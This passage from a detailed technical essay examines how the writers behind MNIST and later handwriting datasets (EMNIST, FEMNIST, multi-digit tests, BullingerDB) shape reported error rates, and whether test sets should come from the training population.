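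Yadav and Bottou are almost certainly right that the field workers' digits come last in the test set. They matched the images one by one and found that the last 4,999 were SD3 images 35,000 to 39,998 in their original order. A faulty matching method would not produce such a long unbroken sequence. The sequence also begins exactly where the field workers' share should begin under the makers' own recipe. The field workers' digits are the cleaner ones in both accounts, which differ only on where those digits are. A researcher who used the web page to compare the two groups would swap their error rates, and might conclude that the students' handwriting was easier to read.

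The two halves also come from very different numbers of people. The students' half seems to be a random selection from all 250 students in the test set, with about 20 digits each. The field workers' half comes from only 48 people, with about 104 digits each. Yadav and Bottou acknowledge that 48 is a small number but are not very worried, because these clean images contribute little to the total error.

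Grother's blocks of 50 field workers give an idea of how much the choice of 48 people could matter. His error rate of 1.7% had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across the blocks. If every digit were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a smaller spread:

√(0.017 × 0.983 ÷ 5,345) ≈ 0.18 points

Here 5,345 is the average number of digits in a block. The observed spread is larger, presumably because some people write more clearly than others, so digits from the same person tend to be similarly easy or hard to recognize. For a program like Grother's, choosing another 48 field workers would typically change the error rate on their half by about 0.3 points, and the score on the whole test set by about half that. Yadav and Bottou calculate margins of error as if the 10,000 digits were independent, so their margins are probably a little too narrow for predicting how a program would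 do on other people's digits.

The small number of field workers may also have affected a comparison between the published digits and the 50,000 lost ones. Every program that Yadav and Bottou tested made slightly more errors on the lost digits. For example, a version of LeNet 5, a larger successor of LeNet 4, misread 0.82% of the published digits and 1.08% of the lost ones. Yadav and Bottou attribute the difference to researchers having spent 25 years choosing programs by their scores on the published digits. Students wrote about half of each set, so their share can't explain the difference. But if the 48 field workers wrote more clearly than the others, that would contribute to it.

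### What a single score hides

Mixing the training sets and mixing the test sets have different effects. A program trained on both groups has examples of both groups' habits, so it should read the students better than a program trained only on field workers. Mixing the test sets does nothing to the program. It combines two error rates into one:

overall error rate = (share of students × error rate on students) + (share of field workers × error rate on field workers)

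On an even mixture, Grother's program trained on field workers would score:

(0.5 × 6.8) + (0.5 × 1.7) = 4.25%

A person who saw only the 4.25% overall error rate could not tell that the program made four times as many errors on one group as on the other, because a program that misread 4.25% of each group's digits would get the same score.

The overall score also depends on each group's share of the digits. MNIST has equal shares from the two groups, but students wrote only 21% of the digits on NIST's two discs. The table shows how the choice of shares affects the scores of Grother's two programs and of an imaginary one that reads both groups equally well.

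| | Error on field workers | Error on students | Score with 50% students | Score with 21% students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on field workers | 1.7% | 6.8% | 4.25% | 2.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.65% | 3.6% |
| Imaginary program | 4.25% | 4.25% | 4.25% | 4.25% |

The program trained on students appears to be the better of the first two when the groups have equal shares, but the program trained on field workers appears better with the proportions on NIST's discs. Which mixture is more correct depends on whose handwriting the program will have to read. Equal shares were convenient for the makers of MNIST because they had far fewer students than field workers and used all of the students' digits.

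These scores are for programs trained on only one group. A program trained on MNIST's own training set learns from both, so the gap between the groups is probably smaller. Neither the makers of MNIST nor Yadav and Bottou give separate error rates for the two halves of the test set. In 2026, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* still listed as an open question whether some writers, or some of NIST's ways of collecting digits, produced harder images.

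Since students wrote half of the test digits, the error rate on their digits can be at most about twice the overall rate. The version of LeNet 5 that Yadav and Bottou tested misread about 82 of the 10,000 digits. If ten of those were field workers' digits, the error rates would be 0.2% for field workers and 1.4% for students, a sevenfold difference. Ten is an assumption, but it would fit Yadav and Bottou's remark that the field workers' images contribute little to the total.

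The same limit helps to interpret AT&T's own progress. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, proposed the kind of distance measure, tolerant of small distortions, that AT&T had used in its 3.16% entry in 1992. On MNIST, LeCun and colleagues report an error rate of 1.1% for the method. Part of the apparent improvement must come from the test set, because half of it now consisted of easier digits. But an error rate of 1.1% means about 110 mistakes. Even if all of them were on students' digits, the program misread no more than:

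110 ÷ 5,001 ≈ 2.2%

The error rate on students therefore fell by at least 0.9 points, or about 30%, unless the students in the MNIST test set had unusually legible handwriting. The easier half of the test set can't explain that part of the improvement. A likely reason is that nearly half of the training digits now came from students, even though AT&T had fewer than a third as many training digits as in 1992. The group had also changed how it prepared the images and may have refined the method, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

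## What have later datasets done with the writers' identities?

Unlike the published MNIST files, SD19, NIST's collected edition of 1995, includes an arrangement of the characters by writer. This is close to the index of writers that participants had asked for in 1992, and it lets anyone building a dataset from SD19 choose whose handwriting to use for training and whose for testing.

That decision determines whether an accuracy figure measures how well a program reads more digits from the writers it was trained on, digits from new writers in the same group, or digits from a group it wasn't trained on.

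### The groups in SD19

NIST divides the forms into eight partitions, named hsf_0 to hsf_8, with no hsf_5. "Hsf" stands for "handwriting sample form". The form counts below come from the 1996 test by Wilson and colleagues.

| Partitions | Writers | Forms |
|---|---|---|
| hsf_0 to hsf_3 | Census field workers (the writers of SD3) | 2,100 |
| hsf_4 | High school students in Bethesda, Maryland (the writers of TD1) | 500 |
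| hsf_6 to hsf_8 | Other Census employees | 1,069 |

In the 2016 edition of its guide, NIST places all the Census writers in Suitland, Maryland, where the Bureau has its headquarters. NIST's documents from the 1990s place the 2,100 field workers across the country. The 2016 description may be true only of hsf_6 to hsf_8. In that case, SD19 has three groups of writers, and the label "Census employees" covers two of them.

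*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) reports that NIST advised users to keep the students' characters only for testing, because they are harder to read. Following this advice gives 344,307 digits for training and 58,646 for testing. The test then measures how well a program reads the writing of a new group, as the 1992 conference did. The training set is larger than in 1992 because the other Census employees add about 121,000 digits to those in SD3, but it still includes no students.

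Cohen and colleagues count 814,255 characters in SD19, while *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* gives 3.9 million. The larger figure probably counts the same characters several times, because NIST supplies them in four arrangements, sorted by writer, by class, by class with some capitals and lower-case letters merged, and by the box on the form. A developer who trained a program on one arrangement and tested it on another would be testing it on its training images.

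### EMNIST: one large pool

By 2017, several research groups had programs that read more than 99.7% of MNIST's test digits correctly. Cohen and colleagues point out that errors in the labels start to matter at that level. They wanted a harder dataset that programs written for MNIST could use without changes, so they created EMNIST by converting all the digits and letters in SD19 to MNIST's 28 × 28 format. NIST had originally stored the images in its own format, which is awkward to open on modern computers. Its web page for SD19 now refers readers to EMNIST.

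Cohen and colleagues saw some merit in NIST's advice to test on the students, but questioned whether the two groups were similar enough. They therefore pooled all the writers and drew new training and test sets at random. EMNIST comes in six versions:

| Version | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| By_Class (all characters) | 62 | 697,932 | 116,323 |
| By_Merge (all characters, similar capitals and lower-case letters merged) | 47 | 697,932 | 116,323 |
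| Balanced | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 |
| Digits | 10 | 240,000 | 40,000 |
| Letters | 26 | 88,800 | 14,800 |
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |

None of the six versions keeps NIST's division between Census employees and students, though a user might assume that By_Class and By_Merge do, because they have the same names as two of NIST's own arrangements. Each of these two has 116,323 test images, but the students wrote only 82,587 characters in all, so at least 33,736 of the test images must come from Census employees. In every version, one image in seven is for testing, as in MNIST.

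Cohen and colleagues write that MNIST's makers had also pooled the images and drawn them at random. In fact the makers had assigned whole writers to one side or the other. Cohen and colleagues don't say whether EMNIST keeps writers apart. If they drew the images one at a time, almost every writer is in both sets. A typical writer in SD19 has 113 digits, of which about 97 would go into training and 16 into testing. The probability that none of the 113 would land in the test set is:

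(6/7)¹¹³ ≈ 0.00000003

An EMNIST score would then mostly measure how well a program reads new images from people it already knows.

It's hard to say how much that would help a program. In the 1996 test by Wilson and colleagues, the error rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for people whose handwriting the system was trained on than for other writers outside the two main groups. But its training data included the test digits, so the difference probably overstates the advantage of merely knowing the writer.

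### Why the same network did better on EMNIST

Cohen and colleagues tested simple networks on the original MNIST and on two of the new sets, EMNIST's MNIST-sized version and the larger Digits version. A network with 10,000 units in its middle layer correctly classified 97.5% of the test digits in the MNIST-sized version and 97.2% in the Digits version. Networks of every size did better on both new sets than on the original.

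Cohen and colleagues attributed the improvement to how they had prepared the images. They blurred each image slightly, cropped it to the digit and left a border of only two pixels, whereas MNIST's digits have a wide margin. The digit therefore fills more of the picture and keeps more detail.

The mixture of writers had changed too, although they do not mention this as a cause. Students wrote half of MNIST's test digits but only 14.6% of the digits in SD19. A random draw from the whole pool would give the students about that share of the test. Suppose a network misreads students' digits twice as often as Census employees' digits, as the 1996 system did with the students and the field workers. If *c* is the error rate on Census employees, the overall rates are:

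half students: (0.5 × 2*c*) + (0.5 × *c*) = 1.5*c*

14.6% students: (0.146 × 2*c*) + (0.854 × *c*) ≈ 1.15*c*

The error rate would fall by almost a quarter even if the images were unchanged. This estimate is rough, because the networks trained on EMNIST were also trained on a smaller share of students' digits and may have recognized them less accurately. Running the same networks on MNIST's digits, prepared in the new way, would separate the two causes.

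The students wrote an even smaller share of the letters in SD19, 5.8%. A program could be much worse at reading the students' letters than everyone else's with little effect on its EMNIST score.

Cohen and colleagues also cite results from other researchers who used SD19's digits, with accuracies from 96.29% to 99.19%. These researchers divided the data differently, so the figures don't rank their programs reliably. Cireşan and colleagues achieved the highest accuracy by combining seven deep networks. Their error rate on the NIST digits was 0.81%, three times their 0.27% on MNIST. Cohen and colleagues do not say whose digits were in the NIST test. If Cireşan and colleagues followed NIST's advice, 0.81% is the error rate on students after training on Census employees, and modern networks had nearly closed the gap that Grother measured in 1992. If they tested on a random mixture, most of the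 test digits came from Census employees, and the figure is weak evidence of how well the networks read students' writing.

Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standardness Clouds Meaning* that researchers often trust a well-known dataset without checking whether it suits their purpose. They examined MNIST's labels and found them well defined. But a dataset with well-defined labels can still be the wrong test for a program that must read another group's handwriting.

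### FEMNIST: every writer a separate client

FEMNIST, part of a 2018 benchmark called LEAF, groups characters by writer. It is meant for research on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared program without sending their data to a central computer. Each simulated device, called a client, holds only one writer's characters.

Random pooling spreads the differences between writers evenly over the training and test sets. Researchers use FEMNIST to study these differences. One client may have only crossed sevens and another only plain ones, so changes that improve the program for the first may make it worse for the second.

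A FEMNIST score can still measure different things, depending on which images the researcher holds back for testing. If the researcher holds back some images from every client, the score measures how well the program reads new images from known writers. If the researcher holds back whole clients, it measures how well the program reads new writers, who will mostly belong to groups already in the training data. To repeat the 1992 test, the researcher would have to hold back every student's images.

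The method of averaging also affects the score. Students filled in 13.6% of the forms in SD19 but supplied only 10.1% of the characters, so an average that counts every writer equally gives them more weight than one that counts every character equally. Scores for individual clients are more informative than either average because they can reveal a few people whose handwriting the program reads badly.

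### Whole numbers by one writer

FEMNIST keeps a person's characters together for training, but a program still classifies them one at a time. Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, wanted a test in which a program could compare several digits by the same writer. In her example, 62985, the last digit could pass for a 9, but the clear 9 in the middle looks different, so the last digit is more likely to be a 5. Yadav and Bottou's numbering identifies the writer as one of the students.

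Wagstaff used the writer records that Yadav and Bottou had recovered in QMNIST, and made three test sets of 10,000 numbers each: US postal codes, amounts on cheques, and times of day. She built them as follows:

1. She kept MNIST's 539 training writers and 535 test writers on their original sides, and divided the other 2,505 writers between the two sides at random.
2. For each item, she chose a valid number, such as a postal code in actual use.
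3. She chose one of the test writers at random.
4. For each digit of the number, she chose at random one of that writer's images of the digit.

She then trained seven programs on the MNIST training set and had them read each digit separately. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the error rates of four of the programs.

| | Single MNIST digits | Postal codes | Cheque amounts | Times |
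|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (200 decision trees) | 2.89% | 10.13% | 10.71% | 7.53% |
| Support vector machine | 2.07% | 7.00% | 7.86% | 5.15% |
| Five-layer neural network | 1.27% | 4.15% | 4.60% | 3.09% |
| Seven-layer neural network | 0.83% | 2.99% | 3.32% | 2.29% |

The best program misread fewer than one digit in 100, but it got about one postal code in 33 wrong. Only 37,988 of the 100,000 possible five-digit codes are in use, and about half of the program's wrong answers were codes that don't exist, which the post office could send to a clerk. Misread cheques are harder to catch, because almost any string of digits is a possible amount. The support vector machine's worst mistake on a cheque was $70,000.

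None of the seven programs compared a doubtful digit with others by the same writer, so the results don't show how much that would help. The results are a baseline for programs that do make the comparison.

### How many of the test numbers did students write?

Wagstaff does not report separate error rates for students and Census employees. Her division of the writers shows roughly how much each group counts, however. MNIST had already used all 500 students, half of them for testing, so the 2,505 writers she added were all Census employees. Subtracting MNIST's 574 field workers from the original 2,100 leaves 1,526 field workers among those she added, and 979 employees from the later partitions. A random division would put about half of each on the test side:

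| Group | From MNIST's test set | Added, approximately | Share of test writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 250 | 0 | 14% |
| Field workers | 285 | 763 | 59% |
| Other Census employees | 0 | 490 | 27% |

She picked a writer at random for each number, so students wrote only about one number in seven. More than a quarter of the numbers were written by employees whose digits are in partitions that MNIST never used. On those numbers, the test measures performance on people from outside the training groups, though their handwriting may not be very different. The 1996 system read the digits of 570 of these employees about as well as it read the field workers' digits.

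The smaller share of students may explain a result that Wagstaff noticed. If a program misreads a fraction *e* of single digits, and its mistakes are independent, it should misread this fraction of five-digit codes:

1 − (1 − *e*)⁵

The formula gives 4.1% for the seven-layer network, whose *e* on MNIST is 0.83%, but the network misread 2.99%. The support vector machine misread 7.00%, also below the predicted 9.9%. Wagstaff suggests that the digits in postal codes occur with different frequencies from those in MNIST, and that some digits are easier for programs to read than others.

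The change of writers would push the error rate in the same direction. Suppose again that students' digits produce twice as many errors as everyone else's. The seven-layer network's 0.83% on MNIST would then consist of about 1.11% on students and 0.55% on field workers. With students writing 14% of the codes, and all the Census employees treated alike, the expected error rate is:

0.14 × [1 − (1 − 0.0111)⁵] + 0.86 × [1 − (1 − 0.0055)⁵] ≈ 3.1%

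That is close to the observed 2.99%. The same assumption gives 7.6% for the support vector machine, which accounts for most of its shortfall. The rest could come from the digit frequencies, or from a few writers with very difficult handwriting. Two misread digits in the same postal code make only one code wrong, so the error rate for whole codes is lower when the mistakes are concentrated in fewer codes.

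Wagstaff also mapped the errors by the first two digits of the postal code. The support vector machine misread 13% of the codes in the sector that includes Puerto Rico, but only 1% in one covering part of Massachusetts. She assigned writers to codes at random, so the regions differ only in which digits their codes contain, not in how people there write. Puerto Rico's codes, for example, begin with two zeros. Some of the variation must also be chance, because a typical sector has only about 100 of the 10,000 codes.

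As Wagstaff acknowledges, the numbers are also less realistic than they look, because she assembled them from digits that people had written in separate boxes for various strings. When someone writes a whole number in one go, the digits may touch or lean on each other, and a program would first have to separate them. Geist had found that step the hardest in the second conference.

Her files record who wrote each number, so another researcher could calculate separate error rates for students and Census employees from a program's existing answers. Her software also accepts any list of writers, so someone could use it to make a test of only students' numbers, train a current network only on Census employees' numbers, and measure how much of the 1992 gap remains.

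## Should a test set come from the same population as the training set?

The makers of MNIST thought that training on one group of writers and testing on another was a poor basis for comparing learning methods. By contrast, *Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that falling error rates on well-known test sets often come from programs fitting those sets too closely, and that new benchmarks should prioritize data unlike the training data.

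People disagree partly because they want a test for different purposes. A researcher with a new learning method wants to know whether it beats the old ones, while a census office wants to know how many of its forms a program will misread.

### The argument for using one population

1. The purpose of a test is to find out which learning method works best.
2. A fair comparison changes the method and keeps everything else the same.
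3. If the test writers come from another population, a program's score also depends on whether its training data happened to include their habits.
4. The training and test writers should therefore come from one population.

The conference scores show how much this luck can matter. In the table published by Wilkinson and colleagues, Kodak moved ahead of six entries from other organisations by adding crossed sevens to its training set, without changing its method.

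Statistical theory gives another reason to use the same population. If the training and test images come from one source, and the program is not too complex for the number of training examples, its error rate on new images will probably be close to its error rate on the training images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that most machine learning research assumes a single source. Without that assumption, a low error rate on field workers' digits does not guarantee a low error rate on students' digits.

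Even when the training and test sets come from the same population, results can differ for other reasons. LeCun and Cortes's *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* lists error rates of 5.0% and 3.09% for what appears to be the same method, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, without preprocessing. Both results used MNIST, so the difference must come from details that the list leaves out, such as the number of neighbours.

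### The argument for using different populations

1. People who use a program need to know how well it reads the handwriting they will give it.
2. That handwriting seldom comes from the people who supplied the training data.
3. A program can do much worse on another group, and a test on more people from the training group cannot reveal this.
4. A test should therefore include people from a population that is missing from the training data.

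The 1992 results support the third step. If Grother had tested his program only on field workers he had held back from training, he would have found an error rate of 1.7% and had no reason to expect 6.8% on the students.

The conclusion is harder to defend as advice to a census office. The students all attended one high school, and nobody knows whether the public writes more like them or more like the field workers. An office that expected a 6.8% error rate might be as wrong as one that expected 1.7%. It needs a test on a sample of its own forms, as NIST and the Census Bureau recommended. The test should resemble the intended use, whether or not it also resembles the training data.

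A test on an unfamiliar group of writers can still be useful, because if a program fails badly on one such group, a buyer has some reason to worry about others. The strength of that reason depends on whether programs that do badly on one unfamiliar group also tend to do badly on others, and later experiments provide some evidence on this.

The risk of overfitting, which the survey raises, is a weaker reason for changing the population. When researchers choose programs for years by their scores on the same test images, fresh images from the same population are enough to reveal overfitting. When Yadav and Bottou tested LeNet 5 on the lost MNIST digits, its error rate rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 5.1 points for Grother's program on the students.

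### Running both tests

One proposal at the 1992 meeting was to run two tests, one on the same population as the training set and one on a different population, to serve both researchers and buyers. But the same-population test can show how much harder the new group's digits are in themselves only if that group supplies both the training set and the test set, as the students did in Grother's test.

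*BullingerDB* (Peer, Scius-Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) includes separate tests for familiar and unfamiliar writers. Its nearly half a million lines come from the letters of Heinrich Bullinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss church reformer, and his correspondents. For the 144 people with at least 50 letters each, about nine-tenths of the letters are for training and the rest are for the first test. The other 652 people appear only in the second test.

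TrOCR, the best program tested, had a character error rate of 9.1%. This rate is the number of character additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. TrOCR did worse on short lines and on some styles missing from the training data.

The second test is closer to holding back some field workers than to testing on students, because everyone in it belonged to the same circle of correspondence. It is also not a clean test of new writers, because people who wrote to Bullinger only occasionally may have differed from his regular correspondents in language or education. A recognition program produced the answer key, which had a character error rate of 6.5% on 50 pages that people had transcribed by hand. If the key is less accurate for the occasional writers, programs will appear to read those writers worse than they do.

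### A limit on the error for a new group

Ben-David and colleagues asked when a program trained on one population can be expected to work on another. Their answer is an upper limit on its error rate:

error on the new group ≤ error on the old group + ½*d* + *λ*

The other two terms depend on the type of program, meaning all the programs that a given learning method could produce:

*d* = 2 × the largest difference between the groups in how often two programs of this type disagree

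*λ* = the lowest total error, old group plus new group, of any single program of this type

The limit follows from counting disagreements. Let *h* be the trained program and *h\** the program that achieves *λ*.

1. Whenever *h* is wrong about an image from the new group, either *h\** is wrong too or the two programs disagree. The error of *h* on the new group is therefore at most the error of *h\** there plus their rate of disagreement there.
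2. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement on the new group is at most ½*d* higher than on the old group.
3. Whenever they disagree on an image from the old group, at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is therefore at most the sum of their two error rates.
4. Adding these up gives the error of *h* on the old group, plus ½*d*, plus the errors of *h\** on both groups, which are *λ*.

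Ben-David and colleagues prove this for problems with two classes, such as separating fours from nines. The four steps also work for ten digits, but the allowance for estimating *d* from a limited sample would need to change.

If the field workers are the old group and the students are the new one, the error on the old group is Grother's 1.7%. Crossed sevens affect *d* because two programs that agree about plain sevens might disagree about crossed ones, and so would disagree more often on the students' digits. Crossed sevens need not affect *λ*, because one program can learn both forms. A conflict between the groups does affect *λ*, for example when a student's 1 has the same shape as a field worker's 7.

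Grother's figures also give an upper bound on *λ*. After training on students, his program misread 3.5% of the field workers' digits and 3.8% of the students', a total of 7.3%. The best program of the same type can't have a higher total.

### Why the limit does not predict the 1992 figures

The error rate can be anywhere below the limit, so we can conclude from the observed 6.8% only that ½*d* + *λ* was at least 6.8 − 1.7 = 5.1 points.

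It is also likely to be far too high, because *d* takes in every difference between the groups that a program could detect, including differences that cause no mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence by training a program to tell the two groups' images apart. If it is wrong at a rate *e* on an even mixture, then ½*d* is at least about 1 − 2*e*. Grother's calculations imply that an ideal program would assign no more than 22.5% of sixes and 37.5% of eights to the wrong group:

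sixes: 1 − (2 × 0.225) = 0.55

eights: 1 − (2 × 0.375) = 0.25

If the recognition program belonged to a type flexible enough to sort the images this well, the middle term alone would be at least 55 points for sixes and 25 for eights. Grother had to assume normal distributions, so these numbers are rough, but both are far above the observed rise of 5.1 points. Ben-David and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied their theory to product reviews. For two of their sources, book and DVD reviews, the divergence alone was well above one half, the error rate from guessing whether a review is positive or negative.

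The limit puts the two directions of testing in the wrong order. *d* and *λ* stay the same if the groups change places, so the only difference is the error on the group used for training, which was 1.7% for the program trained on field workers and 3.8% for the one trained on students. The limit is therefore 2.1 points higher for the program trained on students, yet that program had a lower error rate on the unfamiliar group, 3.5% against 6.8%.

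An office can estimate *d* from images alone, so it could compare new forms with the training forms before anyone had typed the answers. Estimating *λ* requires correct labels from both groups, and an office with plenty of labels for the new group could train on them instead.

### How far does the 1992 result generalise?

WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, includes tests on unfamiliar populations in subjects other than character recognition. In one, a program learns to recognise tumours in tissue from several hospitals and is then tested on tissue from another hospital.

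Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza ran the largest comparison of this kind for handwriting, reported in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* (2024). They used eight programs that read whole lines of text and seven collections in five languages, the oldest from a medieval monastery and the newest from 2011. They trained each program on one collection at a time and tested it on the other six, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 results on unfamiliar handwriting. The table gives average character error rates for four of the programs.

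| Program | Tested on the collection it learned from | Tested on another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 5.3% | 38.5% |
| VAN | 6.7% | 37.4% |
| C-SAN | 9.7% | 44.8% |
| Michael | 7.2% | 53.9% |

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza call the results in the last column "terrible", even though these are best-case figures. For each test collection, they report only the result from the training collection that worked best, which a user would not know beforehand.

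The results also suggest that failure on one unfamiliar group can be a warning about others. When the collections were unfamiliar, either VAN or CRNN had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, on all seven, and Michael had the highest on five. This consistency suggests that the error rates depended partly on the program and not only on the luck of its training data. Testing only on familiar collections would not have shown this, since Michael did better than C-SAN on those and worse on unfamiliar ones.

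These increases are much larger than the one in 1992, but they don't measure the same thing. A program that reads whole lines also learns which letters usually follow one another, so a new language or unusual spelling can cause errors even when the writing is clear. In a statistical analysis of all their results, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza found that differences in the text explained more of the error than differences in the images. The 1992 programs read single characters without any surrounding text, so their extra errors had to come from the images.

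In the newer study, the effect of the writing's appearance is less certain. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza describe it as modest, but they report a correlation of −0.3 between their visual factor and the error rate. Taken literally, this means that errors became slightly rarer as the images became less alike, the opposite of their interpretation.

A study from Switzerland comes closer to the Census Bureau's problem. *Handwriting Extraction and Analysis of Signature Lists in Swiss Popular Initiatives* (Peer, Gorges and colleagues, 2026) tested existing programs on 443 entries that 418 people had written on forms for a mock petition. One of them, TrOCR, has a character error rate of about 3% on IAM, a standard collection of English sentences. On separate boxes of the Swiss forms, its error rates were between 31% and 44%.

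The best program in the study was an open model from Alibaba, Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both images and text. It had error rates of 6.3% on dates, 23.3% on first names, 29.6% on surnames and 33.6% on addresses. A larger version of the same model did worse in every box. The study did not include the leading commercial models, so its figures are not the best achievable in 2026.

The authors suspect that unfamiliar names and addresses caused many of the errors, and the much lower error rate for dates fits that explanation. They did not train any of the reading programs on similar petitions, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty better training data would remove.

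The direction of the 1992 result has therefore held up well, but its size does not carry over to other cases. NIST's two groups lived in the same country and filled in versions of the same form, so the comparison is a mild case by later standards. It is also unusually clear, because language played no part in it.

### Three remedies

A developer who does not know who will use a program can collect more varied training data. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the digits in SD3 were not varied enough for the best training, and the gains by Kodak and AEG support that conclusion. In theory, combining several sources helps if the mixture resembles the new group more closely than any one source does.

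Variety is easy to produce artificially, but the benefit so far is limited. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza made 100,000 lines of text with 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting. Training on these lines instead of a real collection lowered the error rate on unfamiliar collections by about six percentage points on average, but the programs still got about a third or more of the characters wrong. Bigger programs did no better, though the largest had about 50 times as many adjustable settings as the smallest.

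An office that already has some of the new forms can adapt a program to them. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how to weight a small labelled sample from the new group against a large one from the old group. The more the groups differ, the more weight the new sample should get. With values chosen to resemble their product-review data, their formula gives the old data no weight once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new group. The same reasoning applies to digits, though the threshold would be different. Beyond some point, collecting more digits from field workers can't make up for how those digits differ from the students'.

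Adaptation can also work without labels. The Swiss researchers had a second program that looked for entries by the same person, to catch people who had signed twice. It worked best after training on about 100,000 unlabelled lines from real petitions, and worse after training on a public handwriting collection. Matching writers is a different task from reading, but the result shows that unlabelled forms of the right kind can be useful. *DRA-HTR* (2026) applies adaptation without labels to reading, using seven collections in four languages. It adapts programs only between collections in the same language, which limits the differences in text that caused so much trouble in the larger comparison.

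The new group can be as small as one person. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Writer Adaptation for Real-World Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (2026) describes adapting a formula-reading program to individual writers from a few samples. One of its test sets is relevant to Geist's question of whether the students had simply taken less care. One person wrote 71 formulas normally and then again in seven minutes, or about six seconds each. Comparing the two versions separates the effects of haste from those of personal habit, which a comparison between different people cannot do.

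Adaptation has to start again for each new group, and the samples used for it can't also serve as the test.

Reporting scores by group shows whether either of the other remedies is necessary, though it doesn't correct any errors itself. It also settles much of the dispute over populations, because one test can include several groups, even some missing from the training data, with a separate score for each. A researcher can compare methods on the groups used in training, and a buyer can look at the group most like their own customers. An office can also weight the scores by the mixture of writers it expects, which a single overall score doesn't allow.

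Someone has to record which group each writer belongs to, and each group needs enough people. After training on field workers, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across Grother's blocks of 50 students. Fifty people from each group would have been enough to show the difference between 1.7% and 6.8%, but too few to tell reliably whether a program trained on students had a slightly higher error rate on one group than on the other.
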